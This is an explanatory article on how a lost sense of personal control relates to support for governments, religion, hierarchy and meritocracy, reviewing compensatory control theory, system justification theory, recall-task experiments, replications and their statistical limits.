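# Loss of personal control and support for governments, religion and AI-run systems

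## What a sense of control is and how it is studied

Personal control is a person's belief that they can bring about the outcomes they want and prevent those they do not. Unemployment, illness, war and economic crisis can weaken that belief. Social psychologists disagree about whether people who lose control over their lives defend or turn against the institutions with power over them, such as a government, a church or an employer.

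Spain after the 2008 financial crisis illustrates the question. Unemployment rose steeply, especially among the young. A Spaniard who had lost a job and could not find another might have clung to the belief that the state would put things right, or might have blamed the established parties and voted for a new one. Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues (2022) recount in *Political change as group-based control* that a new party, Podemos, took 8% of the Spanish vote in the 2014 European elections and was the country's third political force a year later. However, election results do not show which voters felt that they had lost control.

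Researchers have given three main accounts of how a lack of personal control affects support for governments, religion and other systems. Compensatory control theorists hold that people who lack personal control restore a sense of order by believing in an outside source of it, such as God, a government or a hierarchy. System justification theorists hold that people tend to see existing social, economic and political arrangements as fair and legitimate, and that depending on a system strengthens this tendency. Theorists of group-based control hold that people who lack personal control regain it by acting as members of a group that can get things done, which often means demanding change. The disagreement also matters for AI-run systems, meaning institutions or services in which AI makes most of the decisions that affect people, because people may lose personal control to them too.

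### Personal control and its neighbours

The definition of personal control given above goes back to the psychologist Ellen Skinner. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) uses it to examine how experimenters try to change people's sense of control. Compensatory control theorists add prediction to the definition. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues) cites their definition of personal control as the belief that one can "predict, affect, and steer events". People can sometimes predict events that they can't influence. For example, a prisoner who knows his release date can predict his future well but do little to shape it.

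A sense of control is also different from actual control. A gambler who throws the dice gently to get a low number feels some control over the result but has none. People can also have control without sensing it, as when a patient gives up on a treatment that would work. Writers in the field do not always keep the two separate. Rodríguez-López and colleagues define personal control as the extent to which a person *can* produce the outcomes they desire, but measure it with a questionnaire about how much control people think they have.

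A sense of control differs from power, which is influence over other people or over things they need. People can have either without the other. For example, a pensioner with a secure income may feel fully in charge of her own life but have power over nobody. *Preexposure to one social threat alters responses to another social threat* measured feelings of control and of personal power on separate scales.

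Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice and not under pressure. A patient who freely asks her doctor to pick the treatment gives up control over the decision but keeps her autonomy. The experiment in *Investigating the impact of eating norms and collective autonomy support* compared two kinds of messages to students. One kind was written to support their autonomy by giving reasons, acknowledging their point of view and leaving them a choice, and the other pressed them to comply.

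Locus of control is a general belief about whether outcomes depend on oneself or on outside forces such as luck and other people. Someone may think that effort usually brings results and still feel helpless when a factory closes. Here too, researchers use labels inconsistently. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, a health study, measured "sense of control" with ten statements, including "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to". *The Mediating Effects of Social Support and Locus of Control*, a study of Jamaican students, used the same statement to measure "locus of control". Another of the ten statements, "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do", comes close to a complaint about power or autonomy. A low score can therefore reflect several different grievances.

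Most of these statements also treat control as something a person has alone. Gibbs and colleagues point out that people in more collectivist cultures often attribute agency to their groups and see fitting in with others as a form of control. They tend to feel less threatened by limits on personal choice than Americans or Western Europeans, who supply most of the evidence in this field.

### The recall task

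A control threat is an experimental task or real event that makes people feel they lack personal control. Experimenters have mostly used a memory task. *God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008), the founding paper of compensatory control theory, used this task. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States.

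In this task, experimenters randomly assign participants to a high-control or low-control group. Everyone recalls something positive that happened to them in the past few months. The high-control group chooses an event over which they had total control, and the low-control group one over which they had none. Participants then describe the event and how it felt in no more than 100 words. Americans in the high-control group wrote about finishing a first five-kilometre run or losing 15 pounds by cutting out sugar. One in the low-control group wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner.

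Participants then rate, on seven-point scales, how feasible it is that God or some other nonhuman entity controls at least part of what happens in the universe, and how far events follow such a being's plan. The average of the two ratings measures their belief in a controlling God. If the low-control group scores higher, compensatory control theorists interpret the difference as a sign that people turn to an outside power when they feel less in control themselves. Kay and colleagues reported such a difference in 2008.

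In other experiments, researchers ask about government or society instead of God. Many use the system justification scale that Aaron Kay and John Jost published in 2003, with items such as "In general, I find society to be fair" and "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness". For some items, agreement lowers the score. One example, from a Hungarian version used in *The New State That We Are Building*, is "Our society is getting worse every year".

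The meaning of a high score on this scale is less clear than the items suggest. Vargas Salfate, Scheffauer and Gil de Zúñiga (2026), in *System justification and democracy*, surveyed 1,365 Americans and found that high scorers trusted the government and the political system more. But the scores had almost no relation to support for banning certain groups from politics, a position that fits poorly with liberal democracy. They also cite earlier findings that high scorers leaned towards Donald Trump in 2016, when he was running as an outsider and his opponents held the presidency. They advise researchers who want to know whether people accept an institution to ask about that institution.

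The recall task comes in several versions. Kay and colleagues asked participants to recall positive events so that a difference between the groups would not simply reflect unhappy memories. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky let participants choose any event. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues asked for an unpleasant event, then had the low-control group give three arguments that the future is unpredictable and the high-control group give three arguments that they control their own future.

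Bukowski and colleagues had judges code 627 memories from a version of the recall task that let participants choose the event. Low-control memories were more often negative and more often about failure. But in 34% of them the writer had tried to do something about the situation, and 21% ended well, so some participants asked to relive a loss of control were describing how they got it back.

### Manipulation checks and neutral groups

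A manipulation check measures whether an experimental task changed the feeling it was meant to change. The recall task has two kinds of check question. One asks how much control participants had *during the event* they recalled. In the American sample of Hoogeveen and colleagues, the averages were 5.89 out of 7 in the high-control group and 2.32 in the low-control group, but this gap shows only that people followed the instructions. The other asks how much control participants feel they have over their lives *now*, with items such as "I have control over my own life". Experimenters need this second kind because the theories concern people's current sense of control.

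Bukowski and colleagues asked 506 Polish adults both kinds of question after giving them one of the three versions of the task or a neutral one, recalling a walk along a familiar route. All three versions changed how people rated the event. The free-choice and unpleasant versions also lowered people's sense of control over their lives, but the positive version, used in the 2008 experiment, did not. Bukowski and colleagues suspect that the positive version mainly reminds people of luck, and so affects their feeling that the world is predictable more than their feeling that they can act on it.

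The versions that did lower personal control had side effects. People who freely recalled an event beyond their control were in a worse mood afterward. The unpleasant version tired people out, and a relatively large number dropped out when asked to think of something bad that they had fully controlled. If an experiment using either version finds a change in political attitudes, bad mood or fatigue may have caused it.

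The timing of the check is also a problem. Kay and colleagues ran theirs in a separate pilot study, reasoning that people who have just affirmed a controlling God may already feel better and report no lack of control. Asking about control first may also interfere, since the question itself might give people a chance to reassert their control. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) dropped the check from one of their six experiments for this reason and still found no effect on conspiracy beliefs.

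Even if the check succeeds, an experiment with only two groups cannot show which group changed. If the low-control group ends up more religious than the high-control group, recalling helplessness may have raised belief in God, or recalling success may have lowered it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by adding a neutral group, whose members recall something unrelated to control.

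Stojanov and colleagues included a neutral group, who described the previous night's dinner. On a 1-to-4 scale of perceived control over their lives, the neutral group averaged 2.96. The high-control group scored about the same, at 2.89, while the low-control group scored lower, at 2.64.

Rodríguez-López and colleagues got a less clear result in Spain in 2015. Participants read that the economic crisis was or was not controllable, then named two of its effects. System justification averaged 3.31 out of 7 in the high-control group and 2.93 in the low-control group, a statistically significant difference. The neutral group averaged 3.11, which did not differ reliably from either. A loss of control may have lowered support for the system, or a reminder of control may have raised it. The task also produced no reliable change in participants' ratings of their own control, so the difference may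 have had some other cause.

### Effect sizes, power and Bayes factors

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The Spanish groups differed by 0.38 points, or about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.52). By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Vargas Salfate and colleagues found an *r* of .51 between system justification and political trust. Squaring it gives .26, so the two measures share about a quarter of their variation. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of .24 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5.

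Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The 2008 experiment on God had nine people in each of the groups that matter here, and Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated its power at 17% or 12%, depending on the size of the effect they assumed. Many researchers aim for 80%, and Stojanov and colleagues calculated that they needed 246 people across three groups to reach it. A study with low power is likely to miss a real effect. When a very small study does find an effect, the estimate is usually too large, because only a large difference could have been statistically significant.

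A Bayes factor is the ratio of how likely the data are under two hypotheses. In the Dutch sample of Hoogeveen and colleagues, the results were 5.41 times more likely if the recall task had no effect on belief in God than if it increased that belief. A reader who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would then be about 84% confident that there was no effect. The usual significance test cannot support this kind of conclusion, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

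### What experiments and surveys can each establish

Participants are randomly assigned what to recall, so an experiment can show that the task caused a difference in attitudes. It can show less about life outside the laboratory, because spending a few minutes remembering a free dinner is much milder than losing a job or living under a government one cannot remove. If an experiment finds no effect, the theory may be wrong, or the task may have been too mild to test it.

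Surveys measure the sense of control that people have built up over years, which is closer to what the theories are about, but they don't show which factor causes the other. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. Lack of control may have drawn them to that belief, but it is just as possible that people who already think God decides what happens conclude that they have less control themselves.

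Support for the state raises a similar problem. *God and the Welfare State* discusses work by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba, who found that demand for a welfare state varies with how much control people feel they have over their lives. They suggest that people who see little link between effort and success want the government as insurance, which is a practical reason to support it and doesn't require a craving for order.

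In Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment, people who felt less control believed more in conspiracies (*r* = −.24), but the recall task lowered the sense of control without raising those beliefs. Poverty, illness or a distrustful temperament could produce such a correlation even if people do not adopt these beliefs to compensate for lost control. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether a drop in control comes before a change in belief, though they cannot rule out a third change that causes both. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* used this method over three years in New Zealand.

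## The view that God, government and order stand in for personal control

Compensatory control theorists hold that people need to see events as orderly rather than random, and that believing in their own control usually meets this need. A shopkeeper who thinks that hard work brings customers, for example, sees her world as orderly. If her trade collapses however hard she works, the world may start to look arbitrary. She can make it look orderly again by believing that something else, such as God or the government, controls what happens.

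In the doctoral thesis *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, which Aaron Kay co-supervised, Friesen (2013) explains the theory with an analogy from the founding paper. A full glass represents the amount of order a person prefers. On most days, belief in personal control fills it. When that belief weakens, the level drops, which feels unpleasant, and the person tops up the glass from an outside source. In principle, any source that makes the world seem less random will do.

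If this view is right, people who feel less control should believe more strongly in outside sources of order. People who lose faith in an outside source should come to see themselves as more in control. And people who lose faith in one outside source, such as the government, should lean more on another, such as God.

These predictions differ from the familiar idea that people in trouble turn to religion for comfort. A loving God who never intervened might comfort a widower without making events less random, so a lack of control should not draw people to such a God.

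On this view, believing in order also helps people act, because effort is worth making only where causes have predictable effects. In their 2023 review, Gibbs and colleagues describe three stages: lack of control makes the world look disorderly, people strengthen their belief in order, and the restored belief lets them feel in control again and pursue their goals. They cite as evidence an experiment by Kristin Laurin and colleagues in Canada. Ethnic-minority participants who read that their society was becoming fairer were more motivated to pursue long-term goals than those who read something unrelated.

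However, some sources of order may discourage effort. *God and the Welfare State*, by Gilad Be'ery and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, describes another experiment by Laurin's group in which reminders of God's control lowered people's motivation to reach their goals. A fair society rewards effort, but effort can seem unnecessary if God decides the outcome. Belief in a powerful external agent may therefore restore a sense of order but not a sense of personal control.

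### Four ways to restore order

Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, reviewed the research and distinguished four strategies. A farmer who has lost two harvests to drought could use any of them:

- She can bolster her own agency, for example by convincing herself that she reads the weather better than her neighbours do.
- She can side with an external agent that she thinks acts on her behalf, such as God or the ministry of agriculture.
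- She can affirm a clear rule that links actions to outcomes in the area where she lost control, such as "fields sown before March survive". Landau and colleagues call this specific structure.
- She can seek out simple, clear and consistent interpretations of things that have nothing to do with farming, such as a horoscope or a tidy theory of history. Landau and colleagues call this nonspecific structure.

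They added nonspecific structure to the list, which implies that people who lack control should sometimes prefer an orderly bad outcome to a disorderly better one. Friesen describes a test in which Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues had participants compare two accounts of a degenerative disease. In one, the patient declined through five fixed stages. In the other, symptoms came in no set order but the prognosis was more hopeful. Although a wish for comfort would favor the more hopeful account, 46% of people who had undergone a control threat preferred the one with fixed stages, compared with 18% of the others.

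Landau and colleagues also pooled 55 studies and found that reduced control was associated with a stronger preference for nonspecific structure (*r* = .25), although a later reanalysis produced a smaller estimate. The pooled studies concern habits of thought such as seeing patterns and inferring causes, so their average does not establish that a lack of control makes people support their government.

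The breadth of the list makes the theory harder to refute. If threatening people's sense of control fails to raise their belief in God, a defender can reply that they restored order in some other way. Religion adds to the difficulty because it can serve several strategies at once. As Hoogeveen and colleagues note, a believer can trust God to step in, expect good conduct to be rewarded, and see the universe as obeying a few fixed laws. A convincing test has to specify in advance which sources of order people will turn to and which they will not.

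### The five studies of 2008

*God and the Government* opened with a test of this kind. After the recall task, half the participants rated their belief in a God who controls events, and the other half rated their belief in a God who created the universe. People who had recalled a lack of control believed more strongly in the controlling God, but the task did not affect belief in the creator God or general religiosity. If the memories had simply made people feel more religious, all three measures should have risen.

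That contrast is the study's best feature, but the groups were so small that finding no difference for the creator God shows little. The much larger replication by Hoogeveen and colleagues tested only the controlling God and did not find the effect.

In the second study, Kay and his co-authors expected a control threat to raise belief in God through a mediator, the rejection of the idea of randomness. Gibbs and colleagues report that participants who recalled a lack of control were more likely to deny that their lives were "controlled by accidental happenings". According to *Out of control* (2009), Tom Rees's Patheos blog post on the early experiments, this denial accounted for the rise in belief.

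People who have just described an event they did nothing to bring about have, if anything, fresh evidence that chance matters, so denying it more strongly looks like a defence against an unwelcome thought. But the participants had recalled pleasant events. A person who remembers an undeserved kindness might feel that someone is looking after her, and this feeling could produce both the belief in God and the denial of chance without any need to restore order.

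In *On the belief in God*, Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008) examined the role of anxiety. They asked 47 people to imagine a frightening scene. According to Rees, the participants pictured themselves alone at night with someone following them, and either saved themselves by phoning the police or saw the police turn up without being called. Among people who imagined the police turning up uncalled, those who felt more anxious afterwards believed more strongly in a controlling God. Anxiety made no difference among those who imagined saving themselves.

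Rees replotted the results and found that the people who had imagined a chance rescue and stayed calm stood out most, with very low belief in God. He suggests that people with little belief in God may be the ones who stay calm when they picture a frightening scene. The experimenters could not rule this out, because they assigned the endings at random but not the anxiety.

The third study in *God and the Government* used survey data from 67 countries. People who felt they had little control over their lives were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility. In the fourth study, a laboratory experiment, threatening people's sense of control made them defend their social and political system and resist changes to it.

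The fifth study tested cause and effect in the opposite direction. Some participants watched a video that portrayed the government as incompetent at keeping order. All participants then pressed a computer key to try to make a green circle appear. The key presses had no effect on the circle, but participants who had seen the video were more likely to report that they controlled it.

This last result supports the glass analogy better than the others. Someone who loses control of her life might sensibly want more from the state because she needs help, but watching officials fail gives her no practical reason to feel more in charge of a green circle. Compensatory control theory can explain the link, since doubts about the government leave the glass partly empty and an illusion of control refills it. A simpler explanation is that watching incompetent people makes viewers feel more capable by comparison.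 Testing the effect with a video about incompetent footballers would help distinguish the two explanations, because people don't rely on footballers for order.

### Whether people have to trust the government

In the 2008 studies, a lack of control raised support for only some governments. In the 67-country survey, the link disappeared where governments were corrupt. In the fourth study, threatening people's sense of control increased resistance to change only among those who trusted the government. Both limits fit Landau and colleagues' requirement that the external agent seem to act on a person's behalf.

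Pitlik and Kouba's insurance explanation fits the corruption result just as well, since people would be unlikely to want insurance from officials who steal the money. People can also demand government action without approving of the government. An unemployed worker, for example, can insist that the state find her a job because she thinks it has failed her. The survey result is therefore compatible with the theory but gives little reason to prefer it to the insurance explanation.

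The fourth study measured something closer to approval. If a control threat affects only people who already trust the government, as this study suggests, it strengthens existing support but doesn't win new supporters. In Spain after 2008, losing a job would then have increased support for the state only among people who still had some faith in it. The theory would predict that those who had none looked for order elsewhere.

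Some later findings appear to contradict the need for trust. Gibbs and colleagues report that people who felt little personal control were more likely to believe in conspiracies by powerful outgroups, including the antisemitic claim that Jews pursue their goals through secret agreements. They also cite evidence that people with a strong desire for structure tend to attribute disputed news stories to deliberate deception by news organisations. People who hold these beliefs don't see the supposed deceivers as benevolent or trustworthy, but the beliefs make events look intended, which some people may find easier to bear than chance.

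The two sets of findings fit together if *believing that an agent controls events* and *supporting that agent* are separate responses. A powerless person might find order in the thought that a hostile elite runs the country, but would then have more reason to oppose that elite. If so, a lack of control can strengthen people's belief in an agent's power whether or not they like the agent, but it increases support only for agents they think are on their side. The belief scale in the first 2008 study measured the perceived power of God and could not distinguish these responses, because most people who believe in a controlling God also approve of him.

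### God and government as substitutes

If God and government both supply order, people who lose faith in one should rely more on the other. Kay, Shepherd and colleagues (2010), in *For God (or) country*, called this relationship hydraulic and reported four studies of it, using students in Malaysia and Canada.

In Malaysia, the researchers questioned university students two weeks before and two weeks after the 2008 general election, as Scientific American's *In God We Trust* recounts. Before the election, the students saw the government as less stable and believed more strongly in a controlling God. Both differences shrank after the election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), a summary from the university where one of the researchers worked.

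The Malaysian study tested the theory outside the laboratory and outside the West, but it had no comparison group, because every student lived through the same election. Belief in God's control could have fallen over those four weeks for other reasons. For example, people waiting for an important result may think more about whether God has a plan for it, and stop once they know the result. That would produce the same pattern even if faith in government were not replacing faith in God.

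The experiments avoid this problem. Belief in a controlling God rose when the researchers led participants to see the government as less stable, and weakened when they led them to see it as more stable. To test the reverse, they told some participants that scientists had concluded God was unlikely to intervene in the world, and others that he might. Those told he was unlikely to intervene supported the government more. Kay and colleagues reported that concerns about order and structure explained these shifts.

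The United States is a difficulty for this view, because many Americans are both very religious and very patriotic. The researchers replied that such people would be even more religious without their patriotism, which nobody can check. Patheos' *How to win elections by changing beliefs in God* (2010) gives a better answer, which is that white evangelical Protestants love their country but distrust its government. People can be loyal to a nation without relying on the state. In a Pew survey that year, 15% of white evangelicals said they never trusted the government, compared with 7% of people with no religious affiliation. The survey only weakly supports this answer, because most evangelicals did not say they never trusted the government, and many had a partisan reason for distrust while a Democrat was president.

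A comparison between the United States and the Netherlands also loosely fits the substitution claim. Hoogeveen and colleagues expected a lack of control to matter less for Dutch religious belief because the Dutch welfare state already provides security. They found a link between low control and belief in a controlling God among Americans but not among the Dutch. But only about a third of Dutch people believed in a personal God or higher power in 2015, while 79% of Americans believed in God in 2016. The Dutch may lack the belief for reasons unrelated to their welfare state, and people rarely compensate for low control with something they consider untrue.

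Be'ery and Ben-Nun Bloom tested whether thinking about God's control reduces or increases support for the welfare state. If God and the state can substitute for each other, support should fall. It should rise if religion makes people more willing to help others or reminds them that God is watching.

The researchers randomly assigned 113 Israeli Jews, most of them religious, to three groups. The first answered questions about God's control before giving their views on welfare, the second first read and summarised an essay arguing that God controls the world, and the third went straight to the welfare questions. On a five-point scale, average agreement that the government should reduce income differences was 3.64 in the first group, 3.53 in the essay group and 3.00 in the third. Compared with the third group, the difference was statistically significant for the first group and just missed the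 usual threshold for the essay group. Support for welfare spending differed in the same direction by about a quarter of a point, and this difference became significant once the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics.

The pattern was weaker in the other two experiments. Among 77 American Jews, the questions about God raised average support for redistribution from 2.47 to 2.76, a difference that chance could easily explain. The questions hardly changed support for spending. In the third experiment, with American Catholics, the reminder again increased support for redistribution. None of the three experiments found the overall drop in support that the substitution claim predicts.

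One result in the American Jewish sample does fit that claim. People who believed more strongly in God's control supported redistribution less, even after adjustment for religiosity and political ideology. This association differed in direction from the effect of the brief reminder. It may reflect years of exposure to a religious community's politics, which a few questions cannot reproduce.

Be'ery and Ben-Nun Bloom asked a different question from the 2010 studies, so their results do not refute those studies outright. Kay and colleagues changed people's confidence that God intervenes, whereas the welfare experiments mainly brought an existing belief to mind. Support for redistribution is also a view about what the state should do, and someone can hold it without seeing the government as a source of stability. The welfare experiments do show that thinking about God's control can affect political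 views through mechanisms other than the need for order.

An earlier study by Laurin's group helps explain when each route dominates. Using much the same questions about God, the group found that reminders of his control reduced support for punishment by the state. Believers may reason that God will punish wrongdoers himself, so the courts need to do less. But many religions teach that God commands people to help the poor, so the same belief can also lead them to want more from the state. Support for state action would then depend as much on what people think God expects of them as on how much control they think he has.

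Be'ery and Ben-Nun Bloom cite research in which people who attended services more often were less supportive of redistribution in the United States, Britain, France and Sweden, but more supportive in Poland, Finland, Austria and the Netherlands. If God and the state were generally psychological substitutes, the relationship should have the same direction in each country. If such a substitution effect exists, local religion and politics can outweigh it.

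### Hierarchy and merit

Hierarchies, like governments, provide order. People in a hierarchy know who gives instructions and who follows them, so a lack of control might make ranks and chains of command more attractive. Friesen points to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality, whose members proclaimed that they had no leader but soon developed a hierarchy. The thesis describes six studies. Friesen, Kay and colleagues published this line of research as a journal article, *Seeking structure in social organization* (2014).

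Friesen first checked that people associate hierarchy with order. He asked 73 Americans how well various words described groups with ranks and groups of equals. They rated hierarchies as more structured, predictable and stable, and equal groups as more chaotic. But they also rated equality as fairer and closer to how people ought to organise themselves. People who are drawn to hierarchy when their sense of control is threatened may therefore not consider it just or legitimate.

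He then gave 99 people the recall task and a short story, about friends planning a holiday or students planning a project, in which nobody was formally in charge. Participants rated each character's contribution, influence and dominance, and Friesen calculated the spread of these ratings. A spread of zero meant the participant saw the characters as equals. The average spread was 2.70 among people who had recalled a lack of control and 2.23 among those who had recalled having it, a difference of a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The choice of story mattered far more, with averages of 3.13 for the holiday and 1.72 for the project.

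In the next experiment he measured preferences for hierarchy at work and added a neutral group. Participants read that the economy was volatile, read that the world was random, or read something unrelated to control. The first two articles increased the preference for hierarchy, but they may have done so without affecting participants' sense of personal control. Reading that events are random directly challenges a person's belief in order, whatever she thinks of her own abilities. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people want order than that losing *personal* control makes them want it.

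In Friesen's most pointed test of why hierarchy appeals to people, a control threat made hierarchies less appealing instead of more when he described them as *unstructured*. This is hard to explain if a lack of control simply makes people submissive. In another experiment, a control threat raised the appeal of jobs that uphold hierarchies even when the jobs had low status, so participants were not just hoping to be the boss.

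The statistical evidence for the mechanism is less secure than this pattern suggests, because the results of the two experiments that bear most directly on why hierarchy appeals depend partly on which participants Friesen excluded. He left out people who rushed or answered carelessly, a reasonable precaution in paid online studies. When he included them, the *p*-values for the key results of the experiment on unstructured hierarchies, and of a companion experiment on people's general need for structure, are known only to be below .20. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05.

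People can also find order in an economic ideology. Goode, Keefer and Molina, in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, studied the belief that hard work guarantees success. In two experiments with Americans, threatening people's sense of control made them endorse this belief more strongly. Lower control also made them more anxious about the future.

Belief in meritocracy works differently from belief in a protective state. It links effort to reward, which is closer to what Landau and colleagues call specific structure than to siding with an external agent. It also implies that people's futures depend on their own actions, so it restores a sense of both order and personal control in someone who has just recalled being helpless.

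The political consequences differ too. In the 67-country survey, people who felt little control wanted the government to take more responsibility. A person convinced that hard work guarantees success has less reason to want that, since she will tend to think the poor could help themselves. Compensatory control theorists can accommodate both responses because both make the world look orderly. But they then need something besides the lack of control, such as a society's common beliefs, to predict whether people will ask for a larger or smaller state.

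### Revisions to the theory

In the largest recent revision to this view, Gibbs and colleagues doubt that losing personal control threatens belief in an orderly world in collectivist cultures. People in these cultures may lose personal control without concluding that the world is chaotic, because they still expect their group to act effectively. Early theorists wrote as if the threat applied to everyone.

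The clearest evidence cited comes from experiments with horoscopes. After their sense of control was threatened, Americans saw a closer match between their personality and a made-up horoscope, while Singaporeans saw a weaker one. But in a second experiment, Singaporeans responded to a loss of control by endorsing horoscopes for a close friend. People in both countries may have needed order, with Singaporeans meeting that need through someone close to them.

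Gibbs and colleagues add friends and relatives to the external agents people may rely on, and suggest that people in more collectivist societies may rely on them more. They also expect motives to differ, with Americans perhaps turning to God or government to regain the confidence to pursue their own aims, and people in collectivist societies perhaps doing so to strengthen cooperation. One study they cite links religion to self-control in the United States and to social ties in Korea.

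Much of this remains conjecture. Most of the evidence in the review concerns how people in different cultures react to having or lacking choice, and only a few of the studies used a control threat. Gibbs and colleagues call for more experiments that manipulate control across cultures. Their argument still narrows the theory, because a control threat that failed to increase support for God or government outside the West would no longer clearly count against it.

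The list of things that can restore order has also grown. The review includes findings that people who lack control are more drawn to gender stereotypes, to the belief that moral questions have objective answers, to businesslike relationships over close ones, and to societies with strict norms. Several of these do not involve a powerful protector. In research on work, job applicants who felt less control preferred structured jobs and felt more confident of success in them, which suggests that clear structure can support personal control directly. Gibbs and colleagues give the example of soldiers who leave the army's strict chain of command for civilian jobs. Many feel less in control afterwards, because the army had made clear when and how they could act for themselves.

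## The view that dependence makes people see a system as legitimate

Compensatory control theorists think people support institutions for the order they seem to provide. System justification theorists think dependence is another reason. They argue that a person who needs an institution for her income, safety or health finds it uncomfortable to believe that it is unjust, so she comes to see it as fair.

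John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory in 1994 to explain why members of badly treated groups sometimes share the low opinion that others have of them. Psychologists already held that people defend themselves and the groups they belong to. Jost and Banaji added that people defend existing social, economic and political arrangements, sometimes against their own interests. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) recalls the questions that led him to the theory, such as why some women feel entitled to lower salaries than men and why poor people often oppose redistribution.

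Marxist and feminist writers had called such beliefs false consciousness, false beliefs that help keep the people who hold them oppressed. Jost accepts that elites spread these beliefs, but he thinks they catch on because people, including those at the bottom, want to think their society is fair. In a later summary, *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, Jost (2021) traces the problem back to Étienne de la Boétie, who asked as a law student in sixteenth-century France why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him.

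### Three needs and a soothing effect

According to Wakslak, Jost and Bauer (2011), upholding a system can meet people's needs to reduce uncertainty (epistemic needs), manage threat (existential needs) and be close to other people (relational needs). Suppose a hotel cleaner believes that her low wage is fair. She does not have to wonder how else wages might be set, or worry that the people with power over her would cheat her. She can also get along with a manager and a family who think the same.

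According to the theory, this belief soothes people and makes them more satisfied with things as they are. *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification* reports two studies of this effect. In the first, people who endorsed a system-justifying ideology felt less moral outrage and guilt about inequality, and were less supportive of helping the disadvantaged. In the second, the experimenters had participants read rags-to-riches stories, and these readers showed less outrage, less bad feeling and less intention to help. These results mostly concern how people feel about the hardship of others, so they are weaker evidence that the cleaner feels better for thinking her own wage is fair.

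Jost argues that people are motivated to see their society as just, but not that they always do. He expects the motive to grow stronger, for example, when someone criticises the system, when people think it has existed for a long time or cannot be escaped, and when they feel dependent on it or powerless. Some psychologists doubt that a separate motive exists. For example, *Social identity explanations of system justification* (Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2023) explains the same attitudes by people's attachment to their groups.

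### How dependence differs from a need for order

Compensatory control theory grew out of system justification theory, and Aaron Kay has worked on both. PsyPost's *Why do people defend unjust inept and corrupt systems* describes a review in which Kay and Justin Friesen list four situations that lead people to justify a system, including low personal control and dependence. These two often occur together, since a person who relies on an office for her rent usually has little control over what it decides, but one can occur without the other.

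A woman living on a disability benefit might depend on an office that loses her forms, changes its rules without notice and gives different answers to the same question. Her brother has dealt with the office for her and knows how erratic it is, but he has a good job and claims no benefits. If dependence makes people see a system as legitimate, she should think the office fairer than he does, because she would otherwise have to live with the thought that an unjust office controls her income. Compensatory control theory gives no reason to expect this. Under that theory, she should look for order elsewhere, perhaps in religion or a strict daily routine, because the office makes her life less predictable.

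Suppose the office is reformed and now runs reliably, while the brother's divorce leaves him feeling helpless. Compensatory control theorists would expect him to value the office more, because it is a part of his world that works as it should. On the dependence account, he has no reason to value it more, since he still doesn't need its money. System justification theorists would not be surprised if a well-run office won more support, since their list of needs includes certainty. They differ from compensatory control theorists in expecting dependence to affect support even when a system provides no order.

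Some evidence suggests that dependence increases support for the particular institution a person relies on. Shepherd and Kay's *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* cites a 2009 experiment by Kay and other co-authors, who made participants feel more dependent on either their country or their university. Participants became more supportive of that institution's funding decisions. A general wish for order doesn't by itself explain this, because it could have raised support for either institution. However, reminding people that they depend on a university may also remind them of what it does for them, and gratitude could produce the same result.

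### Dependence and powerlessness

Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost tested the link between dependence and legitimacy in five studies published in 2011. Earlier research had shown that people see an authority as more legitimate if it follows fair procedures and if its decisions favour them. The researchers asked whether dependence has an effect beyond these two.

Three of the studies were surveys about authorities in education, politics and law, and one of them questioned the same people more than once. According to van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality*, people who depended more on an authority had more trust and confidence in it, deferred to it more and were more willing to give it power. But trust may also lead to dependence, since someone who trusts the police may call on them more often and come to rely on them.

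The other two studies were experiments in which some participants depended heavily on an authority and others only a little. The heavily dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and were more willing to comply with additional requests. They also judged their outcomes to be more favourable, although both groups received identical outcomes. Perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for this difference in judgement.

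A second set of five studies, reported in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015), went from dependence on one authority to a general sense of powerlessness. In the first study, which used a nationally representative sample of American employees, people who were more financially dependent on their jobs saw their supervisors as more legitimate. The link may partly run the other way, because people with a fair boss may stop looking for other work and so become more dependent on their current job. In the second study, people who felt more powerless in general saw the economic system as more legitimate.

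The researchers then ran experiments in which they made some participants feel powerless. In one (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015), participants did a task that made them feel either low or high in power, then read about an inequality, such as American working women earning 17% less than men. They also read two explanations of it. One blamed the system, and the other pointed to the disadvantaged themselves, for example to women's choices to leave the workforce. Low-power participants were more likely than high-power participants to choose the second explanation, which excused the system.

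The fifth study added neutral baseline conditions. Van der Toorn and colleagues report that experiencing powerlessness raised the perceived legitimacy of government authorities above that baseline.

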